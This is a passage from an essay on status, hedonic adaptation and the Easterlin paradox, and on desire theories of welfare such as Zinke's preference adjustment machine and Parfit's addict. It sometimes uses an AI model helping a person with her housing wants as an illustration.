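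Michel and colleagues estimate that doubling advertising would lower satisfaction by 0.09 points on a scale from 1 to 4. Their coefficient on the log of advertising over the previous three years was −0.097, though, and multiplying that by ln 2 gives a drop of about 0.07 points, a little under a fifth of the gap between people with and without a job. That would be a big effect for an industry that makes up about one percent of GDP.

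The researchers accept that their results can't be read as strictly causal, because advertising budgets move with many other things in a country's economy. They also did not measure desires, so they can't tell whether people became less satisfied because they wanted more. Newspaper and magazine advertising had large and significant negative links with satisfaction, but television, radio and cinema advertising did not. That is odd if adverts reduce satisfaction by showing people what they lack, since television seems at least as good as print at doing that.

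### Status when machines make most things cheap

If AI makes ordinary goods very cheap, people may spend more on what remains scarce. In *What will be scarce?*, the economist Alex Imas draws a comparison with farming, which employed about 40 percent of American workers in 1900 and employs less than 2 percent today. People can eat only so much, so as food became cheaper they spent their extra income on other things. Imas expects spending to shift from machine-made goods towards what he calls the relational sector, in which a human being is part of what the customer pays for. His examples include teachers, nurses, therapists, chefs and craftspeople.

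He bases part of this forecast on experiments about exclusivity. With Kristóf Madarász, he found that people would pay roughly twice as much for a product after learning that some randomly chosen people couldn't buy it. Participants were anonymous, so they couldn't have been trying to impress anyone, and the random exclusion revealed nothing about the product's quality. With Graelin Mandel, he had people bid for art prints. Being the only copy added 44 percent to the value of human-made art but only 21 percent to the value of AI-generated art, apparently because people felt a machine could always produce another.

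In a comment on Imas's essay, Philip Trammell objects that technology also creates new things to buy. Since the Dark Ages, rich people have spent more than poor people on human performers and craft, and we are now hundreds of times richer than people were then. Yet we spend almost none of our income on human performers, presumably because people have invented so many other things to spend it on. So the purchases of today's billionaires may be a poor guide to what ordinary people will buy once they are as rich, because different products will be for sale.

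Imas and Trammell are mainly arguing about jobs. For welfare, the reason a human-made good is scarce matters more. A nurse's attention is scarce because nurses have only so many hours. A patient gains nothing from other patients being ignored, and a society can share those hours out or train more nurses. The buyer of a unique print, however, is paying partly because nobody else has it. If wealth shifts spending towards care, more supply still helps, but if it shifts spending towards exclusivity, one buyer's gain depends on other people missing out.

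*On relative income and life satisfaction* (2025) compares 101 countries and finds that relative income matters less to life satisfaction in rich countries than in poor ones, while absolute income matters more. This evidence goes against Hirsch's expectation that positional goods would matter more as countries grew richer. Relative income also matters more in countries with greater inequality and less in those where people trust one another. So even if people in a rich AI economy spend more on status, lacking it won't necessarily make their lives worse. A lot may depend on how evenly the economic gains are spread.

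### Taxing the contest, dividing it or caring less about it

One remedy is to tax positional spending. Suppose that identical people choose how many hours h to work, and let c′(h) be the burden of one more hour. Each person works until 1/h = c′(h), where 1/h is the welfare she gains from the income of one more hour. She ignores that her earnings raise the average and so lower everyone else's welfare. If everyone worked a little more, each would gain only (1 − γ)/h, so the best hours for everyone satisfy (1 − γ)/h = c′(h). Under an income tax at rate t, with the revenue shared equally, each person works until (1 − t)/h = c′(h). The best tax rate in this model is therefore γ.

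If the burden of work rises with the square of hours, the best working week is √(1 − γ) times the one people choose for themselves. For people who choose 40 hours, the best week would be about 28 hours if γ is 0.5, and 16 hours if γ is 0.84, the German estimate. The second result is close to the 15 hours Keynes forecast, but this is a coincidence that depends on the assumed burden. The model does show how a society could be rich enough for a short week and still not take it. The extra free time would be a gain if people compare their leisure with others' less than they compare their income, as Solnick and Hemenway's respondents did.

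In the model, every dollar is equally positional, but a real tax would have to avoid penalising people for buying asthma inhalers. Robert Frank, an economist who writes about status, proposes a steeply progressive tax on total consumption because he thinks the biggest spenders set the standards that others try to meet. Taxing only certain luxuries may just move the competition for status to other goods. If machines do most of the work, a tax will save few working hours. It could still raise revenue from things in fixed supply, such as seaside plots, because taxing them doesn't reduce their number.

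Another approach is to give people more fields to do well in. With only one ranking, 10 percent of people would be in the top tenth. With seven unrelated rankings, about 52 percent would be in the top tenth of at least one, and with 22, about 90 percent would. The Finnish finding that narrow groups matter more than the nation is somewhat encouraging, because it suggests people can ignore a very large contest. But adding fields doesn't raise the average rank in any of them. Someone who plays chess well and cooks badly gains only if she cares more about chess, so this approach also depends on people coming to care more about what they do well.

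Correcting people's beliefs about their rank may be easier than raising their incomes or getting them to care less about rank. Most of the Finns underestimated their rank, outnumbering those who overestimated it by almost nine to one, so telling people the truth raised satisfaction with income on average. It would lower satisfaction in a population where people mostly overestimated their rank. Xu and colleagues measured satisfaction only within the survey, so the improvement may have been brief.

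The remaining option is to weaken the concern with rank. In a European survey that Andrew Clark and Claudia Senik analysed in 2010, people who thought it important to compare their incomes with others' reported lower well-being. *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (2025) finds that no stretching or squeezing of the answer scale would reverse that result. But unhappy people may be more inclined to compare. The patient Germans show that some people live with a low γ, but nobody in that study became more patient and then stopped minding what others earned. Concern with rank can also be useful. For example, Finns who learned that they ranked lower in their occupation than they had thought went on to earn more that year.

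The formula can't tell us whether a person would be better off with a lower γ, although it is easy to read it that way. It can be rewritten as

u = (1 − γ) ln(own income) + γ ln(own income / average income)

The second term is negative for people below the average and positive for people above it, so lowering γ reduces a burden for people who are behind and a pleasure for people who are ahead. It also increases the weight on absolute income, so later growth would do more for both. If the two sisters stopped comparing their homes, the one in the flat would lose a grievance and the other would lose whatever satisfaction she takes in having the bigger house.

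## Do people adapt to what they get, or only judge it more strictly?

Suppose the woman in the two-room flat never thinks about her sister again and moves into a bigger home. She rated her life 7 out of 10 before the move, rates it 8 in the first year after it, and rates it 7 again two years later. She may have got used to the house and feel no better than she did in the flat. This is hedonic adaptation, in which a lasting change in circumstances has less and less effect on how a person feels. Or she may be as happy as in the first year but judge her life more strictly, because living in a better house has shown her how good a home can be. This is rescaling, a change in what a person means by a score on a happiness scale.

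If she has adapted, the house no longer makes her feel better, but if she has rescaled, it still does and her answers don't show it. Economists face the same ambiguity when they study whole countries.

### The Easterlin paradox

In 1974 Richard Easterlin, the first economist to study happiness data, found that richer people reported being happier than poorer people, but that Americans showed no lasting rise in happiness as their country grew richer. The modern version of this paradox, in Easterlin and O'Connor's *The Easterlin Paradox* (2020), is that happiness rises with income at any one time, both within and between countries, but countries whose incomes grow faster over the long run do not gain more happiness. Happiness can still rise over time without contradicting the paradox. "Happiness" here means people's answers to questions about their lives as a whole.

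To test this, Easterlin and O'Connor compared each country's average yearly change in happiness with its average rate of economic growth. They found no significant relation among 54 countries with about 28 years of data, or among 96 countries with about 14 years. A country that grew one percentage point faster every year would need 1,000 years to gain one extra point of happiness on a scale that runs to 10, according to the estimate from the first group, or 500 years according to the second. Happiness stayed flat or fell in China from 1990 to 2015, Japan from 1958 to 1987 and India from 1995 to 2019, although all three had some of the fastest economic growth ever recorded.

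The result depends on which countries are in the sample. When Easterlin and O'Connor add formerly communist countries whose surveys began only around or after the low point of their economic collapse, the relation becomes positive and significant. They leave these countries out of their main test because the surveys covered only the recovery, and happiness and income move together in the short run. They make a similar objection to Stevenson and her colleague Justin Wolfers, who found that happiness rises with growth but used many data series that were only about a decade long.

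Easterlin and O'Connor's largest estimate, for the formerly communist countries, is that one extra percentage point of annual growth would take 100 years to raise happiness by one point. They call even this effect small. But a century of that extra growth would leave a country about 2.7 times as rich as it would otherwise have been, and a full point of happiness would be a large gain from that increase in wealth.

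### Two ways to get a flat line

Easterlin and O’Connor mainly blame comparison with other people, whose incomes rise along with one's own. But a person can also compare her life with what she has grown used to. Let c be what she has and r her reference level, the standard she measures it against. Her felt welfare is the gap, c − r. Suppose that in each period her reference level closes half the gap:

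next r = r + ½(c − r)

If she starts with no gap and then gains 10, she feels a benefit of 10 in the first period, and the benefit halves each period after that. She keeps the 10 forever, but the benefits she feels add up to only 20. If what she has grows by 1 every period instead, the gap settles at 2, where growth adds 1 and adaptation takes 1 away, so she keeps getting richer but feels no better. If growth stops, the gap falls to 1 and then to a half.

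In this model, a loss works like a gain in reverse, but Easterlin and O'Connor argue that people adjust differently in a recession. People's mortgage payments don't shrink with their incomes, so they keep judging what they earn against what they earned at the peak.

To illustrate rescaling, suppose people score their lives by where they fall between the worst and best lives they consider possible. If someone's latent happiness (the happiness she actually feels) is 6 on a scale from 0 to 10, she will report 6 out of 10. If her happiness then rises to 9 and her idea of the best possible life rises to 15, she will still report 6 out of 10, even though she is 50% happier.

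Prati and Senik (2026), in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, write this more generally as

reported score = (h − k) / d

where h is latent happiness, k is the happiness of the worst possible life, and d measures how far the scale has stretched. In the example k is 0 and d goes from 1 to 1.5. The whole scale could also shift. If the worst and the best possible lives both improve by 3 points, a latent happiness of 9 again produces a report of 6.

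Both models explain the flat line by rising aspirations, which make people less happy in the first model and change only how they describe their happiness in the second. A series of scores can't show which model is right. Prati and Senik describe a study of applicants to a New Zealand migration lottery. The winners' incomes rose a lot, and they rated themselves higher than they remembered being before the move, yet their well-being scores were no higher than the losers'. The researchers attributed this to rescaling, which some writers call "scale norming", but the winners could also have adapted and misremembered how they used to feel.

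### What people get used to

Surveys that question the same people every year show adaptation better. Prati and Senik report how life satisfaction, measured from 0 to 10, changed among West Germans in the year of a major event, using 27,485 yearly observations from 1985 to 1987.

| Event in the past year | Cases | Change in life satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment ended | 283 | +0.92 |
| Unemployment began | 682 | −0.84 |
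| Husband or wife died | 70 | −0.60 |
| Got married | 434 | +0.21 |
| Household income doubled | – | +0.17 |
| Had a child | 936 | −0.15 |
| Became disabled | 348 | −0.14 |

The income figure is converted from their estimate for the log of income. The change for disability is too small to distinguish from zero. People often start to feel better or worse before an event happens, so the change in a single year can understate the event's full effect.

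Unemployment is the standard example of something people do not get used to. If they did, and their reference levels closed half the gap each year, the loss from unemployment would shrink from 0.84 points to about 0.1 within three years. Harrison (2025), in *Scaling the Easterlin Paradox*, cites a 2008 study by Andrew Clark and colleagues for the finding that most other life events have minimal long-run effects on satisfaction. For example, the rise in satisfaction after a wedding probably fades.

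Disability falls somewhere in between. Prati and Senik point out that accident victims in a 1978 study by Philip Brickman and colleagues rated themselves significantly less happy than the comparison group did, though people often cite the study to show that victims soon return to their old level of happiness. In 2008 Andrew Oswald and Nattavudh Powdthavee found that people adapt to disability only partially. Even that may overstate the recovery, because people with spinal cord injuries seem to use quality-of-life scales differently in the years after the accident. For example, a man who rates his life 6 out of 10 both before and after losing the use of his legs may have a lower standard for a 10 after the injury.

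The German cash trial suggested that people adapt at least partly to income. The economist Bernard van Praag had found one possible reason decades earlier. As people's incomes rise, they say they need more each month to make ends meet, which van Praag called "preference drift". If a man thinks he needs €2,000 a month before a promotion and €2,600 after it, his higher standard offsets €600 of his raise. Alois Stutzer's 2004 analysis of Swiss data linked higher income aspirations to lower life satisfaction. But Prati and Senik note that people with higher aspirations may feel worse or may only be rating their lives more strictly.

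### Asking people to remember

Prati and Senik use a second survey question to correct for rescaling. Starting in 1959, American pollsters asked people to place their lives on a ladder from 0, the worst possible life, to 10, the best possible life for them. They also asked where people had stood five years earlier. Someone who answers both questions in one interview presumably uses the same scale for both. So if people rate a past year lower than they did at the time, one explanation is that their scale has changed.

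In 1959, Americans rated their lives at 6.58 on average. In 1964, they rated their lives at 6.81 and their lives five years earlier at 5.92. The average rating had risen by only 0.23 points, but people in 1964 thought their lives had improved by 0.89. If the two ratings of life in 1959, 6.58 and 5.92, describe the same level of happiness, then people were judging it more strictly by 1964.

Bad memory could explain some of the difference. To measure this, Prati and Senik had 1,647 Americans rate their lives and then, two weeks later, recall where they had stood. The recalled ratings were 0.12 points too low on average, so Prati and Senik add 0.12 to every remembered score, which raises 5.92 to 6.04. If the scale stretched, one 1964 point equals 6.58/6.04, or about 1.09, 1959 points, and the 6.81 becomes 7.42. If the scale shifted instead, it becomes 7.35.

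When Prati and Senik repeat this in five-year steps up to 2008, the small corrections accumulate. If the scale stretches, latent happiness in 2008 was 17.2 on the 1959 scale, about two and a half times its starting level. If the scale shifts, it roughly doubled. Income per person almost tripled over the same period. The method assumes no adaptation took place, so Prati and Senik don't think Americans really became more than twice as happy. They don't try to measure how much of the flat trend adaptation and rescaling each explain, but they suspect both contribute.

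Much depends on the memory correction. In the shifting version, the whole rise would disappear if people underrated their past by about 0.74 points instead of 0.12. That would be a lot of forgetting, but Easterlin explains the gap differently. He thinks people judge their past happiness by recalling their circumstances, such as what they earned, and measuring them against today's aspirations. Aspirations hardly change in two weeks, so a two-week test would miss this error even if it were large after five years. Prati and Senik also asked 557 people in Britain to recall their income from one and two years earlier, and found that the average error was no bigger for the longer gap. This doesn't rule out Easterlin's explanation, because people can remember an old salary perfectly and still misjudge how content they were with it.

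Other evidence strongly suggests that at least some rescaling happens. Ukrainians reported the same average life satisfaction in 2023, during the Russian invasion, as in 2018. Without rescaling, this would mean that they felt as good about their lives in wartime as they had in 2018. After Prati and Senik's correction, their happiness shows a fall of about two points, along with a fall in their idea of the best possible life. The French reported one of their happiest years on record in 2020, when they spent months in lockdown, but the corrected scores show that their happiness fell.

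When Prati and Senik asked Americans directly, 42 percent said their idea of the best possible life had risen over the past five years, 20 percent said it had fallen and 38 percent saw no change. The correction also reverses the result for new parents in the German data. If the scale stretched, having a child raised satisfaction by 0.20 points instead of lowering it by 0.15. Having a child may make people happier and also raise their idea of how good life can be.

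Prati and Senik's corrected scores also match life events more closely than the raw scores do. In a British sample of 990 people, events such as a new job or a paid-off debt explained about 3 percent of the variation in how raw scores changed over a year, and 10 to 11 percent for corrected scores. This support is weaker than it looks, because a woman who has just paid off a debt may conclude that she must have been miserable last year, and her corrected score would then rise even if she had felt fine at the time.

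### Life events on a stretched scale

Harrison looks for rescaling without relying on memory. If a scale stretches, each point on it covers more happiness, so an equally painful event lowers people's scores by less. An event that lowers someone's latent happiness by 1.5 units takes 1.5 points off her score when the top of the scale represents 10 units, but only 1 point when it represents 15.

Harrison used about 650,000 observations of Germans from 1991 to 2022 to study five events: starting a relationship, moving in with a partner, separating, losing a partner to death and becoming unemployed. The effect of unemployment fell from roughly 0.6 points to 0.3. The average effect across all five events, weighted by how precisely each was measured, fell by 35 to 40 percent. The lower figure comes from Harrison's preferred model, which adjusts for people's ages and how common each event was.

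Getting from there to a rise in happiness takes three assumptions:

- the steps on the scale are evenly spaced;
- each event changes people's latent happiness by as much as it did in the early 1990s;
- the worst possible life, at the bottom of the scale, is as bad as it was then.

If all three assumptions hold, the average German score of a little over 7 in recent years would be about 11 on the scale of the early 1990s. The first assumption is fairly safe, since people space the steps evenly when they rate something measurable, such as their height, on a subjective scale. The result depends heavily on the third. Harrison estimates that if the bottom of the scale had dropped by about 4 points, happiness would not have risen at all.

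The second assumption is the hardest to defend, because losing a job may really hurt less than it used to. Harrison found no sign that unemployment hurts less where more people are unemployed, and the effects still shrank when Harrison counted only the first occurrence of each event. But the effects of separation and of a partner's death did not shrink, and a stretched scale should have shrunk all five. The estimate for a partner's death is so imprecise that a fall of 35 percent is just about possible. The decline also remained after Harrison allowed for rising incomes, which counts against the idea that people judge more strictly because they have become richer.

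None of this counts against adaptation, because Harrison measured how much people's scores changed in the year of an event, and they could still get used to it afterwards.

### The reply from Easterlin's side

O'Connor (2026) reports in *The Easterlin Paradox* that reported happiness has risen over long periods in most countries, so neither adaptation nor stricter judgment always cancels out an improvement. But O'Connor denies that these gains follow economic growth. In Nigeria, income per person more than quintupled between 1990 and 2012 while life satisfaction fell. In Brazil, income more than doubled but satisfaction rose only modestly.

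Easterlin thought that full employment and a strong social safety net raise happiness lastingly. His main example is China, where happiness fell in the 1990s as jobs and social protection disappeared, and recovered once the government began to restore them. He also thought people adapt less to changes in their health and family life. The evidence on disability and unemployment fits his view fairly well, but the finding that most other life events have little lasting effect does not fit his view of family life.

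O'Connor's reply works against the claim that happiness scores can never change, but it is weaker against rescaling. People's idea of the best possible life may improve fastest where the economy grows fastest, in which case rescaling would hide the benefits of growth in particular. One could test this by correcting many countries' scores for rescaling and checking whether the corrected trends follow growth. Prati and Senik have a long series only for the United States, but in 2023 Gallup resumed asking people around the world about their lives five years earlier, so a comparison across countries may become possible.

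### What each answer means for supply

If people adapt, giving them more of what they want is partly futile. In the model, a permanent gain of 10 is worth a total of 20. Without adaptation, it would be worth 10 in every period for the rest of the person's life. This is a reason to choose carefully what to supply. For example, an assistant that helps an unemployed man find work relieves a hardship he would probably not have got used to.

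Adaptation is a weaker argument for changing wants than it seems. In the model, felt welfare is what a person has minus her reference level (c − r), so lowering her reference level by 10 helps her as much as raising what she has by 10. The benefit also fades just as fast, because her reference level climbs back towards what she has. If an assistant talked the woman into being content with her current flat, her contentment would fade just as it would if she had moved.

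To do better, the assistant would have to slow her adjustment. If her reference level closed only a quarter of the gap each period, a gain of 10 would be worth 40 in all, and steady growth of 1 would hold the gap at 4 instead of 2. But she would take twice as long to get over a loss. Ideally she would adapt slowly to good things and quickly to bad ones, though getting used to bad treatment is not always good for people.

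If rescaling explains the flat trend in reported happiness, giving people more of what they want has made them happier all along. Their standards have risen without making them less happy, so there is less reason to hold their wants down. If people both adapt and rescale, as Prati and Senik think, then getting more has helped them more than the raw scores suggest but less than the corrected scores suggest.

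Rescaling also makes it harder to tell whether changing someone's wants has helped her. Suppose the woman's latent happiness is 6 and her idea of the best possible life is 15, so she rates her life 4 out of 10. An assistant that lowered her idea of the best possible life to 10 would raise her rating to 6, even if she felt no happier.

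## If welfare is getting what one wants, does changing the want count?

On desire theory, the woman's welfare depends on whether the world is as she wants it to be, not on how she rates her life or how happy she feels. If an assistant talked her out of wanting a bigger home, she would have one fewer frustrated desire. Whether that makes her better off depends on how we add up satisfied and frustrated desires, and on which desires we include.

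Zinke addresses the question assuming that preference utilitarianism is true. She considers a strict view on which we may raise total preference satisfaction only by changing the world to fit the preferences people already have. The opposite view, that we may raise it only by changing preferences, seems like a nonstarter to her, because feeding a hungry man would then count for nothing. She defends what she calls liberal preference utilitarianism, on which satisfaction counts the same however it comes about.

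### Hopeless wishes and clashing ones

Zinke gives two cases against the strict view. In one, your teenage daughter Ann longs to be the next big pop star but has a terrible voice that no singing lessons will fix. You can't change the world to fit her wish, so if you want her to have satisfied preferences, you can only change what she wants, perhaps by encouraging an interest in painting or sport, or by introducing her to punk music.

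In the other case, Ann has grown up and is planning her honeymoon. She wants to go to the mountains and Ben wants to go to the sea. They can afford only one trip and insist on going together, so their current preferences can't both be satisfied. If Ben came to prefer the mountains, both would get what they want.

Zinke thinks it is right to change a preference in both cases, even if the preference is intrinsic and would survive careful reflection. She also challenges defenders of the strict view to explain why existing preferences should take priority over ones that don't exist yet. If satisfying preferences is what has value, it is hard to see why it should matter when a preference was formed.

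The pop star case is less decisive than it looks. Most parents would steer Ann towards painting, but they would also expect her to enjoy it and avoid years of rejection. A hedonist would give the same advice for those reasons. To test whether satisfying a new preference is good in itself, we need a case in which doing so brings nothing else of value.

### The preference adjustment machine

Ann may also have a second-order desire that nobody tamper with her wish to be a pop star. Zinke's reply is to change that desire first. Zinke pictures preferences as a hierarchy in which each one concerns only those below it, so someone who starts at the top and works down never violates a preference that Ann still has. If the hierarchy has no top, that person has to change all the relevant preferences at once.

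A preference that nobody interfere with *this very preference* has no place in the hierarchy, and changing it always violates it. Zinke answers that satisfying every other preference could outweigh this one violation. Her reply also assumes that a preference stops counting once the person no longer has it, which some desire theorists deny.

Without that objection, nothing seems to limit how far the changes could go. Zinke imagines a preference adjustment machine that deletes all of a person's unsatisfied preferences and then gives her the strongest possible preference for everything that is the case. If the number of fish in the Amazon is even, she passionately wants it to be even. Once everyone has been through the machine, they all want the world to be exactly as it is.

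Liberal preference utilitarianism implies that we should all use the machine and are morally obliged to plug other people in too. Zinke finds this counterintuitive, though she tells readers who don't mind it that they can stop reading. John Rawls had similarly objected that people who care only about overall satisfaction would have to be ready "to abandon attachments and loyalties" whenever they expected that doing so would increase satisfaction.

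Zinke concludes that her theory needs a further rule to separate Ann's case from the machine. As an illustration, she suggests that we first satisfy people's actual preferences, counting only those that are intrinsic and would survive ideal reflection, and change preferences only if satisfying them is impossible. This rule would let Ann's parents interest her in painting but would forbid the machine, because it deletes preferences that someone could have satisfied.

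The rule is hard to apply to the woman in the flat. She could get a bigger home by working every weekend for ten years, so her desire can be satisfied, and under the rule the assistant would have to pursue that first. A more sensible version would limit how much a person must sacrifice to satisfy a desire. But any such limit lets a new preference replace an existing one once satisfying the existing one takes too much sacrifice, and we would need some way to decide how much is too much.

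Zinke worries that a preference utilitarian has no grounds for the rule. The natural reasons for it are that people should shape their own preferences, or that changing those preferences threatens a person's autonomy or identity. But on a purely preference-utilitarian view, satisfied preferences are the only moral good, so autonomy has no value of its own. A utilitarian could still adopt the rule as a rule of thumb because attempts to change people's preferences so often go wrong, but that defence would no longer hold once someone built a machine that could change preferences reliably.

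### Ten desires and four ways to count

"Maximising preference satisfaction" can mean several things, and they give different verdicts on changing desires. Suppose someone has ten equally strong desires, six satisfied and four frustrated, and we can do one of three things for her:

- supply what she wants in two of the four frustrated cases;
- remove all four frustrated desires;
- replace the four with ten new desires that the world already satisfies.

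| | Now | Supply | Removal | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied desires | 6 | 8 | 6 | 16 |
| Satisfied minus frustrated | 2 | 6 | 6 | 16 |
| Share satisfied | 60% | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| Frustrated desires | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

If only the number of satisfied desires counts, removing a desire achieves nothing. To help Ann, her parents would have to interest her in something she can do, as well as get her to give up on pop music. Epicurus's advice to cut back one's desires would be useless, but Epictetus's advice to wish for things to happen as they do would be excellent. Epictetus's pupil does through long practice roughly what Zinke's machine does at once.

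The more usual method subtracts frustrated desires from satisfied ones, and under it supply and removal tie at 6. The tie depends on the numbers in the example. If a satisfied desire adds 1 and a frustrated one subtracts w, satisfying a frustrated desire raises the total by 1 + w, because it cancels the loss of w and adds 1. Removing the desire raises the total by only w. Removing two desires is therefore worth as much as satisfying one if w is 1, and removing four is worth as much as satisfying three if w is 3.

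Creating a new satisfied desire adds 1, so replacing a frustrated desire with an equally strong satisfied one improves the total by w + 1, the same as satisfying the old desire would. In *Hidden Desires*, Yu calls this the problem of prudential neutrality. Desire theory seems to imply that it is equally good for a person to get what she wants or to be given a different want that she can satisfy.

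Replacement scores highest in the table because new desires are easy to install and their number is unlimited. Limiting the number doesn't help much. Zinke notes that the machine seems just as wrong if it can only redirect existing preferences. In the example, redirecting the four frustrated desires toward things that are already the case would leave ten satisfied and none frustrated, the same result as satisfying all four. A machine could even keep every desire and change only how strong each one is. Tripling the strength of the six satisfied desires would raise the total from 2 to 14.

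Measuring welfare by the share of desires satisfied favours removing desires over supplying what people want. Oddly, it gives a person whose only desire is for a cup of tea, and who gets one, the same score as someone with a hundred desires, all satisfied. Counting only frustrated desires also favours removal, and some philosophers defend a view like this, on which satisfied desires add no good. On that view, the first half of the machine's work achieves all the good possible, and the second half is pointless.

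### Parfit's addict

In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, Parfit (1984) calls theories that subtract frustration from satisfaction summative. They give each fulfilled desire a positive number and each unfulfilled desire a negative number, depending on the desire's intensity, and add up the numbers. Parfit tests this approach with a hypothetical offer to improve your life by making you an addict.

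Parfit imagines injecting you with a drug that makes you wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire is neither pleasant nor painful, but it becomes very painful if you don't satisfy it within an hour. He gives you ample supplies, so you always can. The injections don't feel good or bad either, and you spend the rest of each day as you do now.

You would probably rather not be an addict, and you may regret it for the rest of your life. But the regret could be much weaker than the morning desire. If the morning desire has a strength of 8 and your daily wish to be cured has a strength of 2, the addiction adds 6 points a day, or 2,190 a year. A summative theory implies that Parfit has benefited you by making you an addict. He finds this implausible. His example leaves out the pleasure and relief that made Ann's case hard to judge.

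Parfit shows that an obvious repair, ignoring desires that a person would prefer not to have, fails for pain. Someone in agony intensely wants not to be in that state, and would much prefer not to have this desire, since without it the state would not be painful. If we ignored the desire, we would have to say that the agony isn't bad for them. Heathwood adds that some people never reflect on their desires and that many animals can't. If only desires that someone wants to have counted, nothing would be good for these people and animals.

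Parfit prefers to count only global desires, which concern a whole life or some part of it considered as a whole. Wanting an injection this morning is a local desire, while wanting not to live as an addict is a global one. You already took the morning desires into account when you formed your preference about the addiction, so a global theory doesn't count them again.

Another of Parfit's examples, a choice between fifty superb years and an indefinitely long life that is barely worth living, supports the same conclusion. If a superb year is worth 100 points and a drab one is worth 1, the long life overtakes the short one in total points in its 5,001st year. Parfit doesn't believe that the long life would be better, and he thinks he would probably globally prefer the short one whichever he led.

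Heathwood (2019) points out in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?* that global theories have trouble with self-sacrifice. A man might divert a runaway trolley onto himself to save five workers because he prefers this outcome to any other. If the best outcome for him is the one he prefers, then dying is in his own interest. A summative theory avoids this result because death deprives him of all the satisfaction he would have had later, but it also implies that the addict is better off.

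### Global desires and the machine

Counting only global desires deals with the addict's case because he doesn't want the addiction beforehand and regrets it afterwards. Zinke's machine would remove this agreement between earlier and later preferences by giving Ann a global desire for exactly the life she leads after using it.

When a person's preferences depend on which alternative they choose, Parfit suggests that the best alternative is the one in which the strongest desires would be fulfilled. The machine makes desires as strong as they can be, so it is the best alternative by that standard too. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* reaches a similar result about a pill that replaces a happy man's attachments with new ones. If the gain to his new attitudes exceeds the loss to his old ones, global preferences alone do not count against the pill.

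The same reasoning applies to Yu's answer to the problem of neutrality. Yu proposes that people have hidden desires, such as a desire not to have their preferences changed in certain ways. Such desires would count against replacing a preference, but a machine that could find them could also remove or outweigh them.

An essay from the Happier Lives Institute argues that a global desire theory has the same implications as the view that welfare is satisfaction with one's life as a whole. If so, the life-satisfaction surveys discussed earlier are better evidence of welfare on a global theory than on a summative one. But lowering the woman's standards might then improve her life, even if she still had two rooms and felt no happier.

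### What a better-informed person would want

Many desire theorists count only informed desires, the ones a person would have if she knew and vividly appreciated all the relevant facts. Heathwood gives the example of a man who badly wants a slice of cherry pie but doesn't know that he has developed a severe allergy to cherries. If he knew, he would probably stop wanting the pie.

The desires the machine creates don't depend on mistakes of this kind. Ann knows that the number of fish is even and wants it to be even. More facts about fish would give her no reason to stop wanting this. She might lose the desire if she learned that a machine had given it to her, but the machine could also make her glad that it did.

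Heathwood doubts that full information must remove desires like the one about the number of fish, or that of Rawls's gifted man whose aim in life is to count blades of grass. He suspects that philosophers who expect it to are assuming that the ideal process also removes desires for things that aren't worth having. That assumption brings in a standard of value that doesn't depend on what people want.

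We could instead ask what Ann, if fully informed, would want for herself before entering the machine, and she might well refuse to use it. If we asked her after she had used it, she would approve. She would know all the facts both times, so we need some other reason to follow one answer over the other.

Under informed-desire theories, changing a want can also be part of a benefit. James Griffin objected to a simple version of the theory, arguing that even if a fully informed version of him would love caviar, he would get nothing out of it until someone trained his palate.

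### Enthusiasm as a test

Heathwood (2019) would count nearly every kind of desire toward welfare, but he distinguishes two senses of the word, which roughly match the action-based and pleasure-based theories of desire. In the behavioural sense, people want whatever they are disposed to try to get, and in the other sense, they want only what genuinely attracts them. He argues that only genuine attraction affects welfare.

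Heathwood borrows an example from Warren Quinn of a man whose strange state disposes him to turn on any radio he sees is off. The man feels no enthusiasm for this and gets nothing out of it, so it is odd to think that turning on each radio makes his life better. Heathwood reads Parfit's addict the same way. As Parfit describes him, the addict takes the drug every morning without finding it appealing, so satisfying the desire does him no good.

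If the drug appeals to the addict, Heathwood accepts that the addiction benefits him, even if he wishes he didn't have it. The imagined case lacks most of what makes real addictions bad, such as rising doses, illness, and worry about getting more of the drug. He compares causing the addiction to introducing someone to a food or hobby they come to love.

This restriction makes the machine harder to build. Heathwood describes a woman in a museum who overhears someone say how horrible it would be to be eaten by a dinosaur, and agrees that she wouldn't want that. She would choose to avoid it over almost anything else, but she is in no danger and feels nothing about it, so satisfying the desire doesn't benefit her. So to benefit people, the machine would have to make them thrilled about having an even number of fish, not merely disposed to choose it.

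The restriction doesn't rule that out. Heathwood explicitly counts desires that people did not form autonomously, and his earlier article *The Problem of Defective Desires* defends counting artificially aroused ones. If the machine could produce real enthusiasm, the desires it produced would pass his test.

The distinction matters more for ordinary attempts to want less. In one version of the earlier example, the woman has stopped looking for a bigger home but still feels a pang at her sister's house. If Heathwood is right, she may still have the desire that matters for her welfare, and it may still be frustrated. He makes a similar point about a smoker who spends a month resisting cigarettes. In the behavioural sense, the man most wants not to smoke, and every day he gets what he wants. But a cigarette is what really appeals to him, and he has a miserable month. Giving up a want by willpower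 can therefore make a person worse off until the attraction fades.

### Desires worth satisfying

Forrester (2024), in *The Desire Machine*, describes surgery that makes people want everything that actually happens, and tries to explain why they should refuse it. He considers requiring that any change make a person's desires more coherent. The operation would fail this test because the new desires differ so much from the old ones. But an adult's desires also differ greatly from those she had at five, and growing up isn't a mistake. The test also addresses only whether someone should have the operation, not whether life afterwards would be worse.

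Forrester's own solution is that desires, like fears and beliefs, can be fitting or unfitting. A fear is fitting if its object is dangerous, and a desire is fitting if its object is worth wanting. The more fitting a desire is, the more its satisfaction adds to welfare. People who have had the operation want every injustice in the world to happen, and satisfying that desire does them little or no good.

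We can test this on the ten desires. Suppose each original desire has a weight of 1 and each of the ten installed ones has a weight of f. Forrester adds up only satisfied desires, so supply scores 8 and replacement scores 6 + 10f. Supply wins if f is below 0.2. If we also subtract frustrated desires, supply falls to 6 and replacement's score doesn't change. Replacement would then tie even if the installed desires were worth nothing, because it also removes the four frustrated original desires.

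By this arithmetic, the operation also couldn't make the person worse off than she is now, since she keeps her six satisfied desires. To show that it would, Forrester needs another part of his story, in which people who want nothing to be different lose all motivation and become lethargic. They would never take up the projects that could have given them other desires worth satisfying.

Forrester accepts that his solution gives up the idea that a person's actual desires determine what is good for her. What is worth wanting can still differ between individuals. Dog food, for example, is worth wanting for a dog but not for its owner. In the case of the woman in the flat, an assistant could treat her wish for a room for her son as more important than her wish for a house as big as her sister's. But the assistant would then be judging which of her wants are worth satisfying, and one attraction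 of desire theory was that it left this judgment to her.

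## When wants change, do the old ones or the new ones count?

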